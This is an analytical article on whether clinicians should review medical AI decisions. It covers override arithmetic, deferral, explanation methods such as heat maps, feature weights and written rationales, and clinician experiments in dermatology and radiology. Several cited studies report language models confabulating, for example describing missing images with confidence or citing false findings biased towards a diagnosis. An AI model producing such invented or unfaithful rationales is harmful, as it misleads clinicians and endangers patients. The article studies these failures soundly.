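Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes a program with tighter limits, UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the targets and limits in advance, and the program can withhold advice or send the patient to get help.

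The danger of letting the AI decide alone is that nobody will notice if it gets worse. Suppose its error rate rises from 10% to 15%, and clinicians audit 50 random cases. There is more than a one in five chance that they will find five errors or fewer, no more than expected at the old rate. With 200 cases, the chance of finding no more errors than expected at the old rate falls to about 3%. A hospital that saves on review should expect to spend some of the savings on audits large enough to detect such a change.

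### The argument against physician review

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argue that AI alone will soon provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. They say that language models already rival or outperform physicians at five cognitive tasks, and they expect the gap to widen. The tasks are gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms humans who use AI, and that having physicians correct its errors is likely to make care worse.

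The last step relies mainly on meta-analyses in which human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the humans. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives two reasons for this. People, especially experts, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and physicians who rely on AI may lose the skill to check it.

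Emanuel gave a simpler reason in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026). If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, he said, a doctor who corrects it has many more chances to introduce an error than to fix one. The arithmetic supports this, since 1,000 cases would contain only one AI error to fix. Suppose clinicians are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's. To fix as many errors as they introduce, they would have to be about 250 times as likely to stick to a right answer as to a wrong one when the AI disagrees. For the colorectal endoscopists, who chose well, the ratio was 2.7.

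The evidence that AI is already that much better is weaker. In one cited study, OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that in another study, Google's AMIE chose appropriate treatment in 90% of 159 simulated visits, while primary care physicians did so in 37%. But AMIE had no such lead when it interviewed real patients at a clinic.

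Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that most of the evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies found physicians did as well as AI or better. They accept that language models can still behave unpredictably in adversarial tests and that physical procedures need people. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians, so the Swedish trial doesn't contradict them. They forecast that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

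Two of the four authors stand to profit if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in healthcare. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, replies that most JAMA essays have authors who profit from what they recommend, and finds it entirely plausible that doctors who override AI could make outcomes worse. The conflicts are a reason to check which studies the essay relies on, but they don't affect the arithmetic. Curai itself appears to use something close to deferral, since it keeps a team of doctors for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*.

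### The replies

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects that many of the studies are unblinded simulations and that not all of them support the conclusion. He also argues that medicine is more than a set of tasks. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he says that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine.

The second objection doesn't really answer the argument, which is about particular cognitive tasks. A hospital could let an AI decide whether an ECG shows heart disease and still have a doctor discuss surgery with the patient. The objection is more convincing for choices that depend on what a patient wants, because there is no correct answer by which to judge the AI more accurate. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, whose book the essay disputes, accepts that humans sometimes make the AI's result worse.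 He still thinks people are needed to deliver a bad prognosis or guide someone towards the right choice.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji raises what is probably the best objection, that doing better on a measurable step, such as following a guideline, doesn't always make patients healthier. Researchers who study healthcare quality have learned this over decades. Ranji's example is a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care, in which a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failure. This is a good reason to measure patient outcomes before handing decisions to AI. But the trial didn't test AI alone, because clinicians decided what to do with its advice, so Emanuel and colleagues could still argue that the clinicians were the problem.

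According to Southwick, Topol replied that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies weren't based on real-world medicine. Emanuel agrees that real-world studies are scarce and attributes this to the lack of rules about regulation, liability and payment. That may explain why the evidence is missing, but a hospital still has to decide whether the clinician or the AI has the final say before that evidence exists.

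### Whether another kind of review could help

Even if all those experiments are sound, an average loss doesn't show that human review always worsens the decisions of a more accurate AI. Humans had the final say in nearly all of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, so the results are good evidence against giving clinicians an unrestricted veto over a more accurate AI, but not against arbitration or deferral.

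In the running example, changing the rule for overrides gets more cases right without making the clinicians any better at medicine or at judging the AI. Clinicians who override the AI whenever they disagree with it get 800 cases right. Suppose instead that an override counts only if a second clinician, who hasn't seen either answer, agrees with the first. If errors are independent and the question is yes-or-no, this rule allows 64 good overrides and 36 bad ones, which raises the AI's 900 correct answers to 928.

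By the same rule, Emanuel and colleagues are right about an AI that is correct on 97% of cases, because bad overrides would outnumber good ones. Deferring some cases to clinicians can remain useful as the AI becomes more accurate, because the hospital can keep shrinking the group of cases it passes to them, but only while there are some cases on which they are more accurate than the AI. If the AI is right on 99.9% of cases, any review could correct at most one case in 1,000.

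Some of the loss might also disappear with practice. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in studies where AI outperformed its users had never used advanced generative AI before.

### Assigning tasks by accuracy and overlap

Amin and colleagues' model helps choose between a doctor alone, a doctor with AI and AI alone, based on how much information the doctor and the AI each have and how much of it overlaps. The model doesn't cover deferral or arbitration, but a hospital could apply its reasoning to each kind of case. It might give routine ECGs to the AI and leave patients whose symptoms aren't in the record to a doctor with AI advice.

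Sources disagree somewhat about how much clinicians' and AI's errors overlap in practice. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that the overlap is only partial, because radiologists' mistakes often come from perception, fatigue or distraction, while AI's often come from unfamiliar data or missing context. It concludes that clearly separate roles could let each make up for the other's weaknesses. Pranav Rajpurkar and Topol also favour separate roles in radiology, according to Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology*. The larger overlap in the MIRA comparison is less encouraging for this approach. The overlap may differ between reading scans and diagnosing from records, so a hospital should measure it for its own task.

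Testing deferral against AI alone takes fairly little clinician time, because the two arrangements differ only on the cases that the AI would pass to clinicians, which number 200 in the running example. With independent errors, only the clinicians would be right on about 54 of these cases and only the AI on about 26. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 400 tries. With MIRA's overlap, the split would be about 32 to 22, which could easily be luck. The hospital would then need roughly 4,000 cases, with clinicians reading about 800, to have a good chance of detecting the benefit.

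## Choosing an explanation that lets the clinician check the output

Suppose an AI reads a man's chest X-ray and reports a probable cancer at the top of his right lung, but his doctor thinks the shadow is a scar from an old infection. She can't settle the question by looking again, because the AI reads X-rays better than she does. In the running example, with independent errors, the AI is right in 69% of disagreements. An explanation can help her judge whether this is one of the other 31% only if it looks different to her when the AI is wrong.

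Suppose doctors override the AI whenever they disagree with it and its explanation looks wrong to them. The AI is right in 180 of their disagreements and wrong in 80, so these overrides raise accuracy only if the explanations look wrong more than 2.25 times as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If they look wrong in 60% of the 80 cases and 10% of the 180, the doctors make 48 good overrides and 18 bad ones, and the number of correct answers rises from 900 to 930. Mistakes that the doctor and the AI share are much harder to catch. They agree on 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so the ratio for those cases has to be above 36.

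An explanation can also raise accuracy without helping doctors check the AI's output. Doctors who override at random in half of their disagreements get 850 cases right. If they instead override only when the AI's explanation looks wrong, which happens 5% of the time whether or not the AI is right, they get 895. Patients benefit, but only because the doctors override less, and this can't take the total past the 900 they would get by never overriding. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, suspect that something similar happened in experiments where the AI was much better than its users. They ask whether such an AI should work alone.

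Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideally rational reader would gain nothing from an explanation, because the software computes it from the X-ray and the AI's answer, which that reader already has. An explanation can help real doctors by pointing out things they overlook. Its value depends on what each doctor overlooks, so a display that helps a first-year resident may do nothing for a chest radiologist.

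### Heat maps and feature weights

A heat map colours the parts of an image that raised the AI's score for its answer. The usual method is Grad-CAM. A typical image-reading network turns the X-ray into a stack of small grids, each of which records where some visual pattern occurs. Grad-CAM measures how much the cancer score would rise if the values in each grid rose slightly, and the average for a grid becomes its weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, drops negative values and stretches the result over the X-ray:

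heat map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Here each A is a grid and each w is its weight. In one common type of network, the grids are 7 by 7 cells, so on a chest X-ray of 35 by 43 cm each cell covers about 5 by 6 cm, which is too coarse to outline a small tumour.

On a heat map, the doctor can see whether the bright area lies over the shadow or over something irrelevant, such as the letter that marks the patient's right side. But if the AI mistakes a scar for a cancer, the bright area covers the scar just as it would cover a cancer, so the heat map doesn't reveal the mistake. Heat maps are still the default in some fields. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies offered any explanation, and most of those used Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps.

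Feature weights suit programs that also use the patient's record. SHAP, a popular method, takes the difference between this patient's risk and the average patient's risk and divides it among the inputs. Each input's share is what it adds to the risk, averaged over every order in which the software could add the inputs. The doctor might see an average risk of 5%, plus 6 points for age, 9 for smoking and 25 for the X-ray, for a total of 45%. LIME, another method, alters the input many times, for example by hiding patches of the X-ray, and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output.

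These weights let the doctor catch a wrong input. If the man has never smoked, 9 of the 45 points come from a mistake in his record. The weights also show that the AI has already counted his age, so she shouldn't count it again. They don't let her judge whether smoking should add 9 points or 3. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake the associations behind such weights for causes.

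Methods that explain a model after the fact use a second, simpler algorithm to imitate the model's outputs. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that the imitation can't be perfect, because a perfect one would make the original model unnecessary. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that these imitations tend to be least accurate in borderline cases, where a doctor would most want an explanation.

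### Similar cases and prototypes

To find similar cases, a program turns each X-ray into a list of numbers and searches an archive for the images whose lists are closest. The doctor sees those X-rays with their confirmed diagnoses. If six of the ten closest were cancers and four were scars, she learns that shadows like this one are hard to tell apart. But if the program diagnoses cancer and shows only cases with that diagnosis, she sees ten cancers whether or not this man has one. The program should therefore show the closest cases whatever their diagnosis, or the closest few for each diagnosis.

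Guo and colleagues compared similar cases with SHAP and LIME on a decision about whether to do a biopsy, using real chest X-rays and hospital records. The similar cases carried more information about the disease than the weights did. All of them carried far less than the X-rays and records themselves, and none added much to what the doctors' own decisions already contained. (The "doctors" were a set of rules applied to radiology reports, so this is weak evidence about real ones.)

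A prototype model learns a small set of typical image patches during training, such as the spiky edge of a tumour, and scores a new X-ray by how closely its parts match them. Because the score is calculated from these matches, they show how the model reached it, whereas an explanation generated afterwards only approximates the model's reasoning. The doctor can check whether the matched patches look alike, but two patches can match on texture or brightness in a way that she can't see. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, also caution that models that are transparent by design often can't handle data as complex as medical images.

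### Rationales, links and missing data

A language model can write out its reasons. For the man with the cough, it might report a 2.5 cm mass with irregular edges, new since March 2024, and a right pupil smaller than the left. (A tumour at the top of the lung can press on a nerve that controls the pupil.) The model generates this rationale word by word, like any other text, so it may not describe how the model reached its answer.

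Still, some claims in a rationale are much easier to check than others. The doctor may be a poor judge of irregular edges, since the AI reads X-rays better than she does, but she can check the man's pupils in a few seconds.

To check that the shadow is new, she needs the old X-ray, and a link to it saves her the search. If the same shadow was there two years ago and hasn't grown, cancer is much less likely. Fok and Weld give examples of when a highlighted source is enough and when it isn't. A sentence from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to confirm his birthplace. But highlighting a film review's praise for the special effects doesn't show that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

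Links to a patient's record can mislead in the same way. Every linked claim may be true while the software leaves out a 2019 scan that identified the shadow as a scar. Quotations can also inspire too much trust. In a trivia tournament reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026), players tended to trust explanations that contained quotes, although quotes did not predict a correct answer.

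An AI is less likely to leave out relevant evidence if it has to set out competing diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each. Fok and Weld compare the task to finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. Drawing the path to the recommended exit hardly helps, because the reader still has to work out the paths to the other two. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. For the man with the cough, the AI would have to make a case for a scar and for an active infection as well as for cancer, and "treated for tuberculosis in 1998" might appear as evidence for the scar. This format takes longer to read, and a language model can write a fluent case for almost any diagnosis, so the evidence still needs links to its sources.

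A statement of missing data lists what the AI didn't have, such as an earlier X-ray, a side view, or a record of past infections. For a doctor who is less accurate than the AI, it may be the most useful item on the screen, even though it doesn't help her read the X-ray, because it shows her when she knows something the AI doesn't. If she remembers treating the patient for tuberculosis, she may have something close to a broken-leg case, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks and so has good reason to overrule it.

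Ordinary software should produce this statement from a log of what the AI received, because a language model's own account is unreliable. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, asked models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro about images without supplying any. On average, the models described the missing image, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that researchers often use in testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented medical images also tended to show disease. If an upload fails, then, a doctor could receive a detailed rationale for an X-ray that never arrived. (These models are no longer the newest, but a log costs very little.)

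### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what caused the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. An explanation that cites irregular edges would be plausible but unfaithful if the program had responded to the hospital's name in the corner of the film.

One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to remove a fact it cites and see whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six mostly small models this way on 150 medical exam questions. In one question, about a newborn with a heart defect, a cleft palate and a small jaw, GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect among its reasons. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not. Overall, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

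That figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray would make the same diagnosis without the cough, but she could still have honestly cited it as evidence. Overlapping evidence could also explain why correct answers did worse on this test than incorrect ones (21% against 40%), since well-supported answers stay the same when a clue is removed. The same doubt applies to an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, described in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), in which only about 10% of the steps in models' written reasoning individually affected the answer.

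Other tests don't have this problem. Turpin and colleagues, whom the same review cites, steered models' answers with biasing cues that the models' explanations never mentioned. Models trained to reason at length give more faithful explanations, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that even these weren't entirely faithful.

In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) show that even recent models can give a plausible rationale alongside false findings. They paired 40 real chest X-rays with computer-generated photographs of patients. Half of the photographs showed a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggested, and half showed a harmless lookalike. One X-ray showed a mass at the top of the lung. Given only the photograph with the harmless lookalike, Claude Fable 5.1 described the pupils as roughly symmetric. Given the X-ray as well, it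 described the right pupil as smaller, which such a tumour can cause.

Without an X-ray, the three models tested (the others were GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) reported a significant abnormality that wasn't there in 25% to 37.5% of the harmless photographs. With the X-ray, they did so in 45% to 57.5%. The researchers chose the lookalikes to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary patients. The increase is more worrying, because the X-ray biased the models' descriptions of the photograph towards a single diagnosis. This made the rationale more coherent but less accurate, so a doctor who judged it by its coherence would have been more convinced. A doctor would have caught the error by looking at the patient's eyes.

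An AI can also give a right answer for bad reasons. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports flawed rationales in 35.5% of the cases in which an early GPT-4 model chose the right answer to an image quiz. If that were true of the AI in the running example, and doctors reversed every yes-or-no answer that had a flawed rationale, they would make about 320 right answers wrong. Even if they also corrected all 100 errors, the number of right answers would fall from 900 to 680. To avoid a net loss, no more than one in nine of the AI's right answers could have a flawed rationale. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But even a clearly false claim in a rationale is usually a reason to order a scan or ask a colleague, not to reverse the diagnosis.

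Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps the reader check the answer. This seems right. If the shadow really is new since March 2024, that is evidence of cancer even if the AI never compared the two X-rays. A printout of every number in the network would be perfectly faithful, but it wouldn't help the doctor check the answer. Faithfulness matters more to people who need to know how the AI will behave on future patients.

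### Explanation or validation

Explanations are most clearly useful to developers. Suppose a program has learned to detect collapsed lungs by recognising the tubes that doctors insert to treat them. It will score well on old X-rays but miss the untreated patients who most need it. A few dozen heat maps could reveal this before the program reaches a hospital. *Clinical deployment environments* defends explanations as tools for developers, risk managers and auditors, but accepts that they can't yet establish whether a particular recommendation is correct. Developers can also test directly for shortcuts like the chest tubes. Banerjee and colleagues describe RoentMod, which edits a disease into an X-ray without changing the rest of the anatomy, so that researchers can see whether the AI's other findings change when they shouldn't.

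Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a well-known model of pneumonia deaths that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk of dying. Using the model to decide who could go home would therefore have been dangerous. People who put validation first are right that the model did what it was trained to do, and that nobody should use it for a decision it hasn't been tested on. But a trial might have exposed the problem only after some patients with asthma had been sent home, while anyone who could see the model's weight on asthma would have known beforehand.

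Explanations also matter to patients. A doctor who recommends a biopsy should be able to say why, whether or not the law requires it. Borra and colleagues write that clinicians can't justify or contest recommendations they don't understand. For the man with the cough, though, "this shadow wasn't there two years ago" is a better justification than a heat map, and he doesn't need to know how the network works to contest a record that lists him as a smoker. Ploug and Holm argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025) that current ideas of explainability don't accommodate patients' interests.

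The case for validation often starts with a comparison to drugs. Afroogh and colleagues note that doctors have used acetaminophen (paracetamol) safely for decades, although nobody fully understands how it works. Evidence from trials that it works was enough to justify using it. Babic and colleagues think regulators should treat medical AI in much the same way and, at least when the risks are high, ask for well-designed clinical trials of how a system performs when its users work with it. In their view, explanations produced after the fact give doctors only "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the system works. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, which draws on a 2021 critique by Ghassemi and colleagues, similarly concludes that current methods can't provide the reasons behind a prediction for an individual patient.

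Requiring explanations could also reduce accuracy if it ruled out the best models. A transparent model that is right on 88% of cases instead of 90% would make 20 more errors per 1,000 if it worked alone. But patients receive the team's decision, so the transparent model could still be the better choice. Suppose that when doctors disagree with the model, they keep their own answer in 80% of the cases where they are right. With the opaque model, they also keep it in 40% of the cases where they are wrong, and the team gets 892 of 1,000 cases right. If the transparent model's reasons cut that 40% to 20%, the team gets about 922 right. The case for choosing a less accurate but transparent model therefore depends on evidence that its reasons improve doctors' choices enough to make up for its lower accuracy.

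Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness. If an AI's predictions determine who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would accept a somewhat less accurate model whose rules everyone can see in advance.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only if using it to check the answer takes less work than working the answer out. For example, following a path that somebody has drawn through a maze is quicker than finding one. In the experiments they reviewed, explanations clearly produced complementarity only when they allowed this kind of check. Most medical explanations don't, and some answers, such as a prediction that a patient will be back in hospital within a month, can't be verified by anything on the screen.

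The check may also be able to support the AI's answer but not refute it. If a drawn path runs through a wall, the maze may still have an exit, and if a claim about a pupil is false, the man may still have cancer. When an explanation fails the check, the doctor has to work the case out herself and has saved no time.

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without verifying anything, for example by signalling that the model is unreliable, so that people make better use of their own knowledge. The statement of missing data supports them, because it helps the doctor judge when to give weight to what she remembers about the patient, even though she can't use it to confirm that the shadow is cancer. Fok and Weld's rule is still a good one for explanations meant to show that an answer is right, but it is too strict for those that show where the AI is likely to lack information.

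### How to choose

A hospital should start from the errors its AI actually makes, because each kind of explanation exposes some errors and hides others.

| Why the AI is wrong about the X-ray | What could reveal it | What would probably look normal |
|---|---|---|
| It responded to a tube or a marker | Heat map | Written rationale |
| The record wrongly lists the man as a smoker | Feature weights, or a link to the entry | Heat map |
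| It mistook an old scar for a tumour | Link to an earlier X-ray, or similar cases of both kinds | Heat map, or a rationale without links |
| It never received his history of tuberculosis | Statement of missing data | Nearly everything else |

The check should also rely on something the clinician is good at or has access to. For example, it could ask her to compare two dates or look at a pupil. Asking her to judge the edges of a shadow would depend on a judgment the AI makes better than she does. The check has to be quick as well. If reading an X-ray properly takes five minutes and checking the explanation takes four, a busy doctor will skip the explanation, and perhaps the proper reading too.

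The hospital can test the AI's explanations before buying the system. It takes 100 disagreements from its local comparison of the AI and the clinicians, 50 in which the AI was wrong and 50 in which it was right. Clinicians who haven't seen those patients get the X-ray, the AI's answer and the explanation, and either accept or reject the explanation. If they reject it for 30 of the wrong answers and 5 of the right ones, the ratio is 6, above the 2.25 needed in the running example. If they reject it for 30 and 15, the ratio is only 2, and doctors who overrode the AI whenever they rejected its explanation would get 894 cases right, slightly fewer than the AI alone. The test should include the weakest clinicians who will use the system as well as the specialists who helped to choose it.

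If every available explanation looks equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, the hospital should leave the explanation out and spend the money on validating the AI. Such an explanation takes time to read and can make doctors think they have checked the output when they haven't.

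## What explanations did in experiments with clinicians

An experiment on explanations is most useful when it reports clinicians' accuracy separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong, because a single average can mislead. Suppose the clinicians in the running example switch to the AI's answer in half of their disagreements with it, whether or not it is right. The hospital then adds an explanation that makes the AI more persuasive, and the clinicians switch in 70% of disagreements.

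| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cases the AI got right | 810 (90%) | 846 (94%) |
| 100 cases the AI got wrong | 40 (40%) | 24 (24%) |
| **Total** | 850 | 870 |

The clinicians get 20 more answers right with the explanation only because they follow the AI more often, and a memo telling them to do so would have worked as well. A trial that reported only the totals would not show this.

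A rise in trust is even weaker evidence, because clinicians who trust the AI more whether or not it is right may accept more of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average effect of explanations in the experiments they pooled, but that could happen even if some explanations helped and others did harm.

### Four displays for skin diseases

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) compared four ways of showing physicians an AI's diagnosis in one experiment. The 153 physicians worked in primary care and had six years' experience on average. Each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, such as eczema and Lyme disease, and typed up to three diagnoses for each photograph. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence score. The other three groups also saw either a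 heat map, three similar photographs or a few lines of written reasons.

None of these explanations gave the physicians much to check. The similar photographs all had the same diagnosis that the AI had given. The written reasons came from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and not from the program that had made the diagnosis. The researchers gave GPT-4V each diagnosis, correct or not, and asked it to explain the diagnosis.

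The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs because the researchers chose them to produce roughly that accuracy. In testing, the program's average accuracy across the four main diseases was 48%. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each display added.

| Display | First diagnosis right | Any of three right |
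|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar photographs | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written reasons | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Every display helped a great deal, but the differences between them could be due to chance. For first diagnoses, written reasons added 8 points less than the prediction alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 21 points less to 4 points more. After adjustment for experience and other characteristics, the physicians who saw only the prediction had started 6 or 7 points below the others, and all four groups finished within about 4 points of one another. Their gain may therefore have been the largest partly because of who was in that group.

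Accounts of the study disagree about how physicians responded to the written reasons. The preprint's abstract says experienced physicians benefited whether or not the AI was right. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that language-model explanations raised clinicians' accuracy the least and that clinicians did best with only a prediction. The preprint's results are much closer to Zewe's account. Physicians gained when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, their accuracy changed by about 2 points or less with any display, which could easily be chance. Zewe's ranking of the displays is correct for the gains in first diagnoses, though those differences weren't statistically significant either.

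Wrong advice didn't lower the physicians' accuracy, which is why Xu and colleagues call them resilient, but they had very little accuracy to lose. Only those who answered first without AI could show a loss. If they were half of the 153, they saw about 190 wrong diagnoses from the AI. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have started with the right diagnosis in about 22 of these cases, or five or six per display. Accuracy also doesn't change when a physician swaps one wrong diagnosis for another.

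The physicians also resisted much of the AI's good advice. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, compared with about 79% if they had copied it every time. Even if all their right answers came on photographs that the AI had got right, they put its correct diagnosis first less than half the time. They often listed the right diagnosis second or third, and one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60% of cases. A doctor who ranks the right disease second may still test for it, so the 33% probably makes the outcome look worse than it would be in a clinic.

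Written reasons had one apparent benefit, in that the more confident physicians were more often accurate. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. The benefit held even when the AI was wrong, while the other displays lowered the correlation. This is some evidence that written reasons improved the calibration of physicians' confidence in themselves, which is different from their trust in the AI. However, these physicians were wrong nine times out of ten without AI, which left little accuracy for their confidence to match.

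### Lay people and medical students

In the other half of the study, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 photographs. With its help, the participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the AI's 83.3%.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
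| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays rank in the same order in every column. The more a display helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong, as one would expect if the explanations mainly persuaded people. Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. They would therefore raise overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time, even if readers learned nothing from them about when to doubt the AI.

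Three dermatologists also rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, lay people gained 9 points more from written reasons than from similar photographs and 11 more than from heat maps. Fluent text seems to have persuaded them even when an expert rated it poorly.

Xu told Zewe that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but comparing the two groups can't establish it because they did different tasks. Lay people chose between two answers and were right most of the time, so bad advice could lower their accuracy a lot.

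A comparison with 320 medical students is fairer, because they diagnosed the same kinds of photographs as the physicians. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues also classed participants as "deferential" if they misdiagnosed every photograph that the AI misdiagnosed. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students.

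That measure has a serious flaw, because people can meet the definition without deferring to the AI. Each physician saw two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a three in four chance of misdiagnosing all of them. Participants who know less dermatology will therefore look more deferential even if they rely on the AI no more than anyone else. The finding that the most deferential users performed worst without AI, which Zewe repeats, also follows partly from the definition.

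### Seeing the AI first

Xu and colleagues also compared human-first and AI-first designs. Participants in the human-first design answered before and after seeing the AI's output, while those in the AI-first design answered with the output on the screen and again after the researchers hid it.

Whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's output made no clear difference to their final accuracy. Physicians who answered first scored 2 points lower than those who saw the output first, with a confidence interval from 9 points lower to 5 points higher. Lay people who answered first scored half a point higher than those who saw the output first.

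The researchers nevertheless recommend having clinicians answer first, because seeing the AI first seemed to make people more deferential. Among physicians given written reasons, the share who missed everything the AI missed was 19 points higher in the AI-first group. After adjustment it was 12 points higher, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Among physicians given only the prediction, there was practically no difference. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, says clinicians who saw the AI first were noticeably more likely to defer to it, but the preprint's figures for physicians don't support a claim that strong.

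The evidence is better for lay people. The adjusted differences were between 7 and 10 points for all four displays and all in the same direction. None was significant alone, but it would be quite a coincidence for chance to produce all four. (The flaw in the measure matters less here, because random assignment should have made the groups about equally skilled.)

If seeing the AI's answer first led people to give fewer right answers when the AI was wrong, it must also have led to about as many extra right answers when the AI was right, because the final totals were the same. A hospital that makes clinicians answer before they see the AI's advice could therefore lose some of the benefit of good advice, and that loss matters more when the AI is more accurate.

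### Short answers, ranked lists and step-by-step reasoning

Written reasons did much better in an experiment with radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short history and one or two scans. A control group had no AI. The other radiologists saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats:

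- a short answer of about 60 words, with little or no reasoning
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a brief argument for or against each
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, about 190 words long

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step version were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (confidence interval 5 to 19). The short answer added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists.

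The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the instructions changed GPT-4's diagnoses as well as its explanations. It was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a short answer and 65% when it ranked five diagnoses, counting only the first. In one case, a 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket and tumours in her liver. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma of the eye that had spread. GPT-4 gave that diagnosis when it reasoned step by step, but its list of five began with "metastatic carcinoma" and didn't include melanoma.

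Radiologists with the step-by-step version were 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer. GPT-4's one extra correct diagnosis in 20 could account for up to 4.5 of those points if the radiologists accepted nine out of ten correct diagnoses. The gap was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills.

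Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways. In a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did best with the step-by-step format. The researchers also looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. In those cases, the radiologists were right 90% of the time with the short answer, 96% with the list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 78% without AI, so step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list. However, the percentages suggest that this check covered only eight of the 20 cases, and the researchers point out that it leaves out those where the AI's help made the most difference. Step-by-step reasoning may well have helped, but it is hard to say by how much.

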